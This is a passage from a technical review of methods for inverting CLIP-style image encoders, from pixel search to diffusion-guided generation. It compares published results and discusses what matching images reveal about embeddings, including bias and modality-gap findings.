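Total variation rewards only smoothness, not the other properties of natural images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) notes that inversions of a classifier's last layers with this prior don't look much like natural images. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) replaces the search with a second network, which learns from natural images to turn a representation back into a picture. The second network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, but it learns to reduce pixel error, so its output may not match the target representation closely.

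### Why a plain pixel search ends in noise

If the search starts from random pixels, much of the noise in the result is left over from the start. In a linear encoder of ImageBind's size, the search never changes the part of the starting noise that lies in the null space. On average, this part makes up at least 99.3% of the noise's squared length.

Croce and colleagues removed most of this leftover noise by starting from a plain grey image with random variations of at most eight brightness levels. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, 500 steps towards a photograph's embedding still produced an image that looked like noise, so the search itself must have added noise. Faint patterns spread over many pixels can bring the embedding to the target before any recognisable shape forms.

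### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures out of unmodified CLIP models by changing what the search adjusts. Instead of one grid of pixels, they used a stack of layers $P_r$ of different sizes, from a single cell up to 224 by 224. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a target embedding, from either a text or an image.
2. Enlarge every layer to full size, add the layers together, and squash the sum so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1:

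$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

3. Make 32 copies of the image, shift each one by a random amount of up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and add random noise.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each copy and the target in three CLIP models, and average the gradients.
5. Change all the layers at once in the direction that raises the similarity.
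6. Stop after 100 steps.

The software draws a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts the final image out of its centre, to leave room for the shifts. The three models are OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and two OpenCLIP models of the same size trained on different data. For text prompts, Fort and Whitaker also gave some texts a negative weight. For example, they gave "Optical Character Recognition" a weight of −0.3 or −0.6 to stop the search from writing the prompt into the picture.

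### Why coarse layers favour large shapes

The layers change how fast different patterns grow during the search. The search can still reach any image that an ordinary pixel search could, except those with pixel values of exactly 0 or 1, because the finest layer can produce them all by itself. A stack with a layer of every size has about 11.3 million adjustable numbers, 75 times as many as the image.

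Take a row of four pixels built from layers with one, two and four cells, where enlarging a layer means copying its cells. By the chain rule, a cell's derivative is the sum of the derivatives of the pixels it covers. Suppose that the pixel derivatives all have size 1 and differ only in sign. Ignoring the squashing, one step then moves each pixel by these amounts, in multiples of the step size:

| Signs of the four derivatives | One-cell layer | Two-cell layer | Four-cell layer | Total |
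|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| + + − − | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| + − + − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In an ordinary pixel search, all three patterns would grow at the same speed. With the layers, the pattern that brightens the whole row grows seven times as fast as the one that makes alternate pixels lighter and darker. The alternating pattern cancels out within every coarse cell, so only the finest layer can build it. The search therefore tends to reach a high similarity through large shapes before fine patterns have grown much.

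The shifts and the noise also work against fine patterns. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions raises the similarity in some shifted copies but not in others, so it contributes little to the average gradient. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale if it is added to pixel values from 0 to 1. Most of Salman and colleagues' parachute photographs lost their false label at a standard deviation of 0.03, so matches that fragile would get low similarity scores under this noise.

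### How strong is the evidence for the method?

Fort and Whitaker tested the separate components by comparing three pictures. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent image, and also adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. They write that neither the layers nor the random changes are enough alone, but the comparison doesn't include a picture made with only the layers.

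Croce and colleagues' results suggest that random changes can do more than the middle picture suggests. They optimised an image over 32 views, altered by changing colour and position and blanking out parts, and got interpretable pictures from ordinary CLIP without any layers. They ran 1,000 steps, ten times as many as Fort and Whitaker. They also point out a drawback that applies to Direct Ascent Synthesis too. The search optimises an average over altered views, but a head uses the embedding of the single finished picture, so a good picture may not be a close match.

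Fort and Whitaker's only quantitative measure is the power spectrum, which gives the strength of brightness variations at each spatial frequency $f$ (the number of ripples across the picture). In natural images, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, and the spectrum of their generated image has nearly the same slope, whereas white noise has equal power at all frequencies.

The layers could produce much of this slope by themselves. If the stack has a layer of every size and the pixel gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, then doubling the frequency roughly halves the amplitude that a step adds, which divides the power by about four. The slope is good evidence that fine-grained noise doesn't dominate the image, but it can't show that the image contains objects, because random clouds can have a $1/f^2$ spectrum too.

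The rest of the evidence is the pictures Fort and Whitaker show for a range of prompts, including volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags. They report that quality varies between prompts and between runs, and that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no reason they could identify. They say they have no complete theory of why the layers keep the search away from noise.

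### Searching the weights of a coordinate network

A coordinate network, or implicit neural representation, is a small network that takes a position in the picture and outputs the colour there. In May 2025, D'Orazio and colleagues posted a method called implicit inversion, which adjusts the weights of such a network until the picture it produces matches the target embedding. Unlike a pixel value, each weight affects the colour at many positions. The version published in 2026 has five hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 265,000 weights. This is more than the number of pixel values in the image, so the method doesn't work by reducing how many numbers the search adjusts. The network builds the picture from sine waves, with slow waves in its early layers and faster ones in the deeper layers.

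D'Orazio and colleagues normally start the search from a blurred photograph rather than from noise. They look up the photograph whose caption is most similar to the prompt, blur it heavily, and train a coordinate network to draw the result. During training, they repeatedly shift the network's weights in a direction that makes the drawing worse, by about 1% of the weight vector's length, so that the network learns to keep the picture stable when its weights change slightly.

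The main search then takes 400 steps. Its target is the text embedding after rotation into the image region. Another loss term pulls the image's embedding towards a weighted average of the embeddings of eight similar photographs. The learning rate is highest for the low-frequency waves at first and for the higher-frequency ones later, so colours appear first, then shapes, then texture. As in Direct Ascent Synthesis, the search averages over altered copies of the image.

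D'Orazio and colleagues compared methods on 10,000 MS COCO captions. All the methods in this table leave CLIP's weights unchanged. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance is better.

| Method | Fréchet Inception Distance | Cosine with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| direct pixel search (Kazemi and colleagues) | 140.1 | 0.61 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | 161.8 | 0.23 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | 121.6 | 0.37 |
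| implicit inversion, random start | 92.7 | 0.47 |
| implicit inversion, full method | 72.5 | 0.39 |

The pixel search got closest to the captions, with a cosine similarity well above that of real photographs, but its pictures scored much worse than those from implicit inversion. Implicit inversion still scored better than Direct Ascent Synthesis when it began from a random start and left out the rotation and the pull towards real photographs, so borrowing from photographs explains only part of the improvement. Going from one model to three lowered the distance by 40 in these tests, which qualifies Fort and Whitaker's statement that one model is enough and extra models help only marginally.

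The tests of individual components, on 1,000 captions, are harder to interpret. Removing the schedule that moves from low to high frequencies raised the distance from 107.1 to 185.1, and stripes appeared almost immediately. Most of that increase disappeared without the rotation, so the schedule matters a lot when the target has been rotated and perhaps much less when it hasn't. Training the first network without the harmful weight changes gave a distance of 121.0.

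The starting image mainly affects layout and colour. When D'Orazio and colleagues started from a lake and prompted for oranges in a bowl or a pastry shop, the results still showed what the prompt described, but the lake influenced their layout and colour. A starting image with hard edges and neon lights left more visible flaws. In repeated runs of one prompt, their pictures had about seven times the pixel variance of those from Direct Ascent Synthesis.

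Both groups also reconstructed pictures from image embeddings. Fort and Whitaker recovered a picture's main elements, colours and overall layout from 512 numbers, though fine details varied. D'Orazio and colleagues report similar success, but they started each reconstruction from a blurred version of the original picture, so we can't tell how much of the layout came from the embedding.

### Changing the encoder instead

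A third approach keeps the plain pixel search but retrains the encoder. Adversarial training, which makes encoders resist small pixel changes, also tends to make the pixel gradient look meaningful to people, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. In such an encoder, the gradient for "a corgi dog" resembles parts of a dog, so following it produces an image of a dog.

*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2025) describes two encoders of this kind. Ganz and Elad's earlier model, CLIPAG, is a version of CLIP with an adversarially trained image encoder. It can produce attractive pictures, but they are often unrealistic, and the search relies heavily on averaging over altered views. Ganz and Elad take this reliance as a sign that the gradient from a single view still isn't informative enough.

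Their newer model, CLIP-JEM, also learns from the images that the search finds. It treats the cosine similarity as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant:

$$p(I,T)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(I),g(T))\big)}{Z}$$

Here $I$ is an image, $T$ a text, $g$ the text encoder and $Z$ an unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. During training, the software takes a caption and runs a short search, starting from random pixels, for an image with a high cosine similarity to the caption. It then updates the image encoder so that the caption's real photograph scores higher than the image from the search. If the search finds high-scoring noise, the next update lowers its score. A second loss term trains the image encoder to resist small changes that would lower a real photograph's similarity to its caption. The text encoder stays fixed throughout the 20,000 training steps.

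After this training, 50 steps of pixel search from random noise are enough to produce a recognisable picture, without any altered views. Ganz and Elad scored 30,000 pictures for MS COCO captions.

| CLIP-JEM image encoder | Parameters | Fréchet Inception Distance | Cosine with the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 68.3 | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt base | 88 million | 34.8 | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt large | 200 million | 26.7 | 0.32 |
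| ConvNeXt XXL | 846 million | 23.4 | 0.34 |

Switching from a vision transformer to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, halved the distance at equal model size. That was a larger gain than moving from the base to the XXL model. In the same comparison, a large CLIPAG model has two results, 82.0 and 47.6, both worse than CLIP-JEM's 26.7 at that size. Dedicated image generators can do better, such as GLIDE at 12.2 and GigaGAN at 9.1.

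With the ViT-B/32 encoder, CLIP-JEM's distance of 68.3 is only slightly better than the 72.5 that implicit inversion reached without retraining CLIP. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the distance is usually lower when more pictures are scored, and Ganz and Elad scored three times as many for CLIP-JEM. Implicit inversion also benefited from using real photographs.

### Robust encoders and the two kinds of target

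Croce and colleagues ran the same search from grey on encoders that had been made robust with FARE and TeCoA but not trained to generate images. The search had produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but here it recovered the subjects, colours and structure of the original photographs, including small details such as text. Different starting noise mostly gave shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene.

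A likely reason is that faint patterns no longer move the embedding far, so the search has to make larger changes. The limit on the whole change was large enough to allow this, since a typical pixel value could move by about 66 brightness levels. But a large limit alone doesn't produce a recognisable picture, because the search in ordinary CLIP had the same limit and didn't produce one.

The results were checked by measuring the similarity between 100 COCO photographs and their reconstructions using several encoders. Of these, DINO provides the most independent measurement because it isn't a CLIP model.

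| Encoder used for the search | Similarity in ordinary CLIP | Similarity in CLIP with FARE | Similarity in DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The noise images from ordinary CLIP match the photographs very closely in that encoder but are almost unrelated to them in DINO's embeddings. The pictures from the robust encoders resemble the photographs in every encoder, but they are close matches only in the robust ones. Their similarity in ordinary CLIP is 0.70, far below the noise images' 0.99. Retraining the encoder changes which images match, so these pictures don't show that the plain search could have found natural images that match as closely as the noise in the original model.

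Croce and colleagues also used texts as targets. Ordinary CLIP again gave mostly noise, while the robust encoders gave pictures with clearly recognisable features of famous people and paintings. These pictures were less realistic than those from image targets. Croce and colleagues suspect the modality gap makes text targets harder. This is plausible, because the search leaves the region of natural images as its match to the text improves.

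Another possible cause is that a caption leaves out most of what a photograph's embedding can contain, such as the layout, the lighting and the background. Croce and colleagues didn't test either explanation. One test would be to repeat the text searches on a robust encoder after moving the text embeddings into the image region. If the pictures became as realistic as those from image targets, the gap between text and image embeddings would be the main cause.

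## What do the matching images reveal about the representation?

An embedding determines a property if every image that matches the embedding shares that property. Two matching images that differ in the property are therefore enough to show that the embedding doesn't determine it. A search can't confirm that every matching image shares the property, because it returns only a few of them, and which ones it returns depends partly on the start image and the image prior.

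### Reading the matching set

The three-pixel encoder $(x_1,\,2x_2)$ shows how a search can mislead. These four searches all reach the target embedding (0.6, 0.8):

| Search | Image it returns |
|---|---|
| no prior, third pixel starts at 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) |
| no prior, third pixel starts at 0.9 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.9) |
| prior that makes the third pixel equal the first | (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) |
| prior that makes the third pixel equal the second | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) |

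The first two pixels never change because the embedding determines them. The third comes from the start image or the prior. A researcher who always used the last prior would get 0.4 from any start image and might conclude that the embedding contains this value. They would discover the mistake only by changing the prior. Two matching images that differ in a property therefore prove that the embedding leaves it open, but agreement among any number of matching images doesn't prove that the embedding determines it.

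What an embedding reveals about an image also depends on which images we consider. Suppose that in every real photograph the third pixel is as bright as the first. Then only one photograph matches the target, and anyone who knows this rule can work out its third pixel from the embedding, even though images that aren't photographs can match the target with a different third pixel.

Approximate matches are harder to interpret because a head may be able to use the small differences between their embeddings. A property that varies among the matching images may therefore still be readable from the embedding.

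### Pictures from text prompts

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used text targets to study what CLIP had learned. They started from random noise and maximised the cosine similarity between image and prompt, mostly with a ViT-B/16 model. Their prior penalised large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search averaged over rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured copies of the image. The search ran for 3,400 steps, during which the image grew from 64 by 64 to 224 by 224 pixels.

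The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a picture that fits the description. Celebrity names produced recognisable faces, and the image for "an interested person" had enlarged ears. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP can blend concepts, as image generators do. Their prior contains no information about pandas or laboratories, so that information must have come from the encoders.

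An image can contain everything in the prompt but in the wrong combination. For example, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues infer that CLIP represents a prompt more like a set of separate words than a sentence.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tests that inference without a pixel search. Given an image of two objects, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy on three synthetic datasets was 50% to 56%, close to chance. But linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone identified a given object's attribute with 95% to 99% accuracy, and those trained on the text embeddings reached at least 99%. As a control, the researchers trained an encoder to represent attributes without linking them to objects,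 and the same kind of classifier reached only 66% on its image embeddings.

Both embeddings therefore record which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between them hardly depends on it. An inversion that maximises this similarity can swap dog and kitten even if both encoders preserve the difference. Images optimised to match a text embedding show what affects the similarity, which can be much less than either embedding contains.

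### Gender and sexual content in the inversions

Kazemi and colleagues also ran 100 searches for each of ten prompts about people and used a second CLIP model to label each resulting image "man" or "woman". The second model labeled all 100 images "woman" for nurses, kindergarten teachers and midwives, but only one to four in 100 for thieves, students, firefighters, construction workers, mechanics, and people with low-paying or high-paying jobs.

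These counts show the direction of a bias but not its size. If the best picture of a male student had a cosine of 0.50 with the prompt and the best picture of a female student had 0.49, a search that always found the best picture would return a man every time. The second CLIP model may also share the first one's biases, but it labelled at least 98 of 100 images correctly when the prompt specified a gender, so it can recognise both genders in inversions where the gender is clear.

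A comparison of training data is more informative. The researchers inverted the names of nine celebrities with three ViT-B/16 models and counted how many images an automatic safety checker flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. These are the averages per 100 images:

| Training data | Five female celebrities | Four male celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpublished dataset | 66 | 14 |
| LAION-2B | 17 | 11 |
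| LAION-400M | 37 | 11 |

The architecture and search method were the same, so the prior can't easily explain the differences between the models. The training data probably explains them, though other details of training may also have differed.

Harmless prompts such as "A beautiful landscape" also produced flagged images. The words with embeddings closest to that prompt were harmless, like "scenic" and "nature", but those closest to the inverted image's embedding included insults and sexual slang. The image had therefore acquired content that the prompt's embedding didn't specify. This can happen because a search for an image that matches a text embedding seldom gets very close to it, which leaves a lot of room for other content.

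Kazemi and colleagues also report that more training data gives better pictures. They compared ResNet-50 versions of CLIP trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-caption pairs. They support this with example pictures but no measurements, and the three datasets differ in content as well as size. They also warn that CLIP isn't normally used to generate pictures, and that what they found may not appear in its ordinary uses.

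### A diffusion model as the prior

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, used a much stronger prior, the image generator Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The researchers steer this process towards a target embedding $t$:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current noisy version $z$. Removing all of it at once gives a rough estimate $\hat x$ of the finished picture.
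2. The encoder turns this estimate into an embedding, and the software computes its squared distance to the target.
3. The software adds the gradient of that distance to the predicted noise:

$$\epsilon'=\epsilon+w\,\nabla_z\|f(\hat x)-t\|^2$$

4. The diffusion model removes a little of this corrected noise, which also moves the picture's embedding towards the target.

The early steps determine the layout, so the method repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later step eight times. One picture takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

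The targets were the unnormalised embeddings of 200 photographs in a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. For comparison, Shirahama and colleagues searched the full datasets for the real photograph closest to each target. The distances for the generated pictures come from the second of two similar runs.

| Source of the targets | Mean squared distance, generated picture | Mean squared distance, nearest real photograph |
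|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.057 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet | 0.092 | 1.24 |

The image embeddings had an average length of about 2.1, so these distances correspond to cosine similarities of roughly 0.99 for the generated pictures and 0.85 for the nearest photographs. In the first run, every generated picture was closer to its target than any other photograph in the dataset was.

Three computer science students rated each picture against the original photograph on a scale from 1 to 4. In about 90% of their ratings, at least the main objects were recognisable, but the average rating was only about 2.5. Asking the students to name the objects without seeing the original would have been a stricter test.

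One generated wolf had a badly distorted body, and one "grey fox" was unrecognisable although its embedding was very close to the target. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings may depend little on how an animal's body fits together. The wolf proves that an image can have an embedding this close to a real wolf's without correct anatomy. We can't tell from it how much anatomy usually affects the embedding, because the diffusion model might also have drawn a distorted wolf without any steering. Rearranging the legs in real photographs of wolves and measuring how far the embeddings move would test this directly.

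The diffusion model can also make an embedding look more informative than it is. It learned from many pictures, so it can fill in plausible fur or lighting that the target doesn't specify. The same study illustrates this with RCDM, an earlier decoder trained to turn embeddings into pictures. For an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, RCDM's pictures looked plausible, but their average squared distance to the target was 277. The nearest real photographs averaged 71, and the steered diffusion model's pictures averaged 8.6. RCDM's realistic details are therefore weak evidence about what the target embedding contains.

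When Shirahama and colleagues used captions as targets, the resulting images looked nothing like the photographs the captions described. Caption embeddings were about five times as long as image embeddings, but after rescaling them to the same length, only some objects became recognisable, and only barely. These images had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with their captions, far above the 0.25 for the real photographs. Scaling an image embedding up or down by 20% still gave sensible images, so unusual length alone doesn't explain the failure. They conclude that no real photographs have embeddings near those of the captions, which is an example of the modality gap.

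### Human-made and AI-generated paintings

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) uses a pixel search to investigate an existing difference between the embeddings of paintings by people and by image generators. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the two kinds of painting form largely separate groups along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, even though the encoder wasn't trained to tell them apart.

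The separation remains mostly intact when the pictures are converted to greyscale, or shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged again. A classifier given only random crops, each 40% as wide as the painting's shorter side, still gets 94% right. With crops of 10%, it does no better than guessing. Asperti concludes that the relevant information lies at a medium scale, between fine texture and overall composition.

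To find out what moves a painting from one group towards the other, Asperti changed pixels to raise or lower its coordinate along the first direction. Like an attack on a classifier, this search doesn't need to reach a particular embedding, because it has to change only one number. In four examples, changing pixels by at most 12 brightness levels moved the coordinate by 0.21 to 0.47, and the paintings looked almost the same as before. The average movement across 1,474 AI-generated paintings was much smaller, at 0.08, although that test may have restricted the pixel changes more.

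Asperti then tried to explain the direction with interpretable image statistics. Scattering coefficients worked best. They measure how strong edges and textures are at different sizes and how they occur together across sizes. A small network given these coefficients explained up to 60% of the variation along the first direction. But when the search changed pixels to alter this network's prediction, the CLIP embedding moved by only about 0.02, a quarter as far as when the search used CLIP's own gradient.

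Versions of the network that predicted the coordinate better did not always control it better. One version explained 54% of the variation and moved paintings by 0.020, while another explained 60% but moved them by only 0.015. A statistic can correlate with a difference between two groups even if the encoder doesn't respond to it, and a pixel search helps distinguish such statistics from those the encoder does respond to.

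Asperti concludes that CLIP relies on visual evidence that people can hardly see. The search shows that invisible changes are enough to move an embedding along this direction, but it doesn't show that invisible properties separate the original human and AI-generated paintings. The AI-generated paintings also had visibly stronger local contrast, averaging 6.8 compared with 4.6 for the human ones, and contrast was correlated with the first direction. Shrinking and enlarging the altered paintings would help test this. If their embeddings moved back while the two original groups stayed apart, the search would have used something other than the natural difference between the groups.

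### Evidence from real photographs

Pairs of real photographs can also show what an embedding leaves out, and they need no search or prior. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues collected pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. People can easily describe the differences within a pair, such as which way an animal faces. The researchers turned 150 of the pairs into MMVP, a set of questions for language models that accept images.

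The MMVP pairs show that two visibly different images can have close embeddings even when neither looks like noise. But Tong and colleagues picked pairs with this problem, so MMVP can't be used to estimate how common it is. Unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95 can also still be up to 0.32 apart, which is enough for a trained head to distinguish them.

A language model's wrong answer about such a pair doesn't prove that the encoder lost the detail, because the error can have other causes. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model. In LLaVA and Idefics2, this network changed roughly half of each image's nearest neighbours and made it harder to find other pictures of the same bird species. In Qwen2.5-VL, it changed about 90% of the neighbours, yet the search for birds improved.

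Embeddings also contain information that people don't notice in an image. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 47 encoders to predict how a photograph was taken or processed. Encoders trained with captions kept the most information about processing. For some of them, the classifiers predicted the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy. The resizing method was harder to predict, but accuracy was still well above chance for the best encoders.

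Such traces may explain why Radford and colleagues found low similarity between copies of one picture resized by different methods.

Traces of the camera remained even when the researchers covered 95% of each photograph to hide its content. All the caption-trained encoders identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. To test whether such traces matter, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. The task was to find the other photograph of the same scene. When all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query, success could fall from nearly 100% to below 85%.

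Ramos and colleagues suspect that caption training keeps these traces because it rarely uses heavily altered copies of images. When they trained a CLIP-type model with such copies, its embeddings contained less information about the traces. An image that closely matches the embedding of a compressed photograph may therefore have to reproduce traces of the compression, while rearranging the objects might hardly affect the match.

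### Dimensions that classification doesn't need

Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, looked for parts of the embedding that contain little useful information. They computed the directions in which the embeddings of over a million images and a million captions vary, and classed those with the least variation as noise. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, these were 164 of the 768 directions. Each accounts for less than about 0.025% of the total variance, and all 164 together for at most about 4%.

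They removed these dimensions and tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five.

| Encoder | Dimensions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing as many random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

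Removing random dimensions lowered performance more, so the selected dimensions were less useful. But even random removal lowered ViT-L/14's performance by only 1.9 percentage points, which means this test isn't very sensitive to lost information.

"Noise" here means that the dimensions hardly affect this task, though they still respond to some images. In ViT-L/14, the images with the largest components along these dimensions were mostly placeholders that websites show when a picture is unavailable. The dimensions might also contain some of the compression and camera traces. Training Ramos and colleagues' classifiers on only these 164 dimensions would show whether they do.

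Two images can therefore match in everything that matters for ImageNet labels and still have slightly different embeddings. The squared-distance loss penalizes an error in a noise dimension as much as an equal error in any other dimension, so a search may change pixels to reduce differences that don't matter for classification.

### Do people recognise the matches?

Feather and colleagues examined this question in their 2023 paper *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that people see as the same colour. A model metamer is an image that matches a natural image's representation at a chosen layer of a network. The researchers generated model metamers starting from noise, then asked people to categorise them.

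People could usually recognise metamers made by matching early layers. Those made by matching late layers were often unrecognisable to people, although the network still put them in the original's category. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network ignores many properties that other networks do not. Networks trained to resist small changes to their input produced more recognisable metamers, and Croce and colleagues later found the same with robust CLIP encoders.

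These results and the 90% in Shirahama and colleagues' study come from different parts of the matching set, so they don't contradict each other. Feather and colleagues had no prior that favoured natural pictures, while a diffusion model steers every search towards such pictures. To measure how much the prior contributes, one could run both searches on the same encoder, with the same targets and tolerance, and ask people to name the results without seeing the originals.

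### How much meaning do the embeddings contain?

Salman and colleagues used searches similar to Fort and Whitaker's but drew very different conclusions. In January 2024, they concluded from their matches that models built on these embeddings have "limited semantically meaningful generalization capability". Their paper *Unaligning Everything* extends the argument to text. They write that ideally only related images and texts should have similar embeddings, and that current models can't align the two robustly while unrelated pairs can also have similar embeddings.

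Fort and Whitaker conclude from Direct Ascent Synthesis that encoders like CLIP contain rich visual knowledge. Their prior contains no pictures of volcanoes or Cambridge, so if the search still produces recognisable volcanoes, information about what they look like must be somewhere in the encoders.

Both conclusions can be true because they concern different images. Salman and colleagues consider every possible input, including photographs with carefully chosen pixel changes, while Fort and Whitaker consider only the images that their layers, shifts and added noise make likely. Salman and colleagues' February 2024 results fit both conclusions. ImageBind labelled nearly all the original photographs correctly and none of the altered ones, so its embeddings were very informative about the photographs but misleading about images that a search had changed.

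Salman and colleagues test how reliably one output vector identifies an image's content, while Fort and Whitaker's pictures are evidence about what the encoder's weights contain. A text embedding of 512 numbers can't specify every detail of a volcano picture, so many of the details come from the way the encoder's millions of weights respond to pixels during the search.

Salman and colleagues' evidence on sensitivity is stronger than their evidence on shared embeddings. Any encoder with far more inputs than outputs must give some different inputs the same embedding, so shared embeddings are weak evidence about meaning. But only experiments could show that invisible changes to an image are enough to make its embedding match an unrelated picture's.

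Their conclusion about generalisation is incomplete without a measure of how often the failures matter. Generalisation normally means performance on new images of the kind a model will meet, and a search can find failures that almost never occur by chance. CLIP-blind pairs show that some failures occur among ordinary photographs, but not how often. One could estimate this by drawing random photographs, finding each one's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and asking people how often the neighbours differ from it in ways that matter for a given task.

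Fort and Whitaker draw their conclusion without controls. They show selected pictures and don't report how often people can name what is in them. Running the same search on an encoder with random weights would show how much structure the method produces by itself, and running it on encoders trained on datasets of different sizes would show how much comes from learning. Kazemi and colleagues made a rough version of the second comparison, but only with example pictures. Even a recognisable result wouldn't show that the encoder gets the relations between objects right, as the example of the kitten chasing the dog shows.
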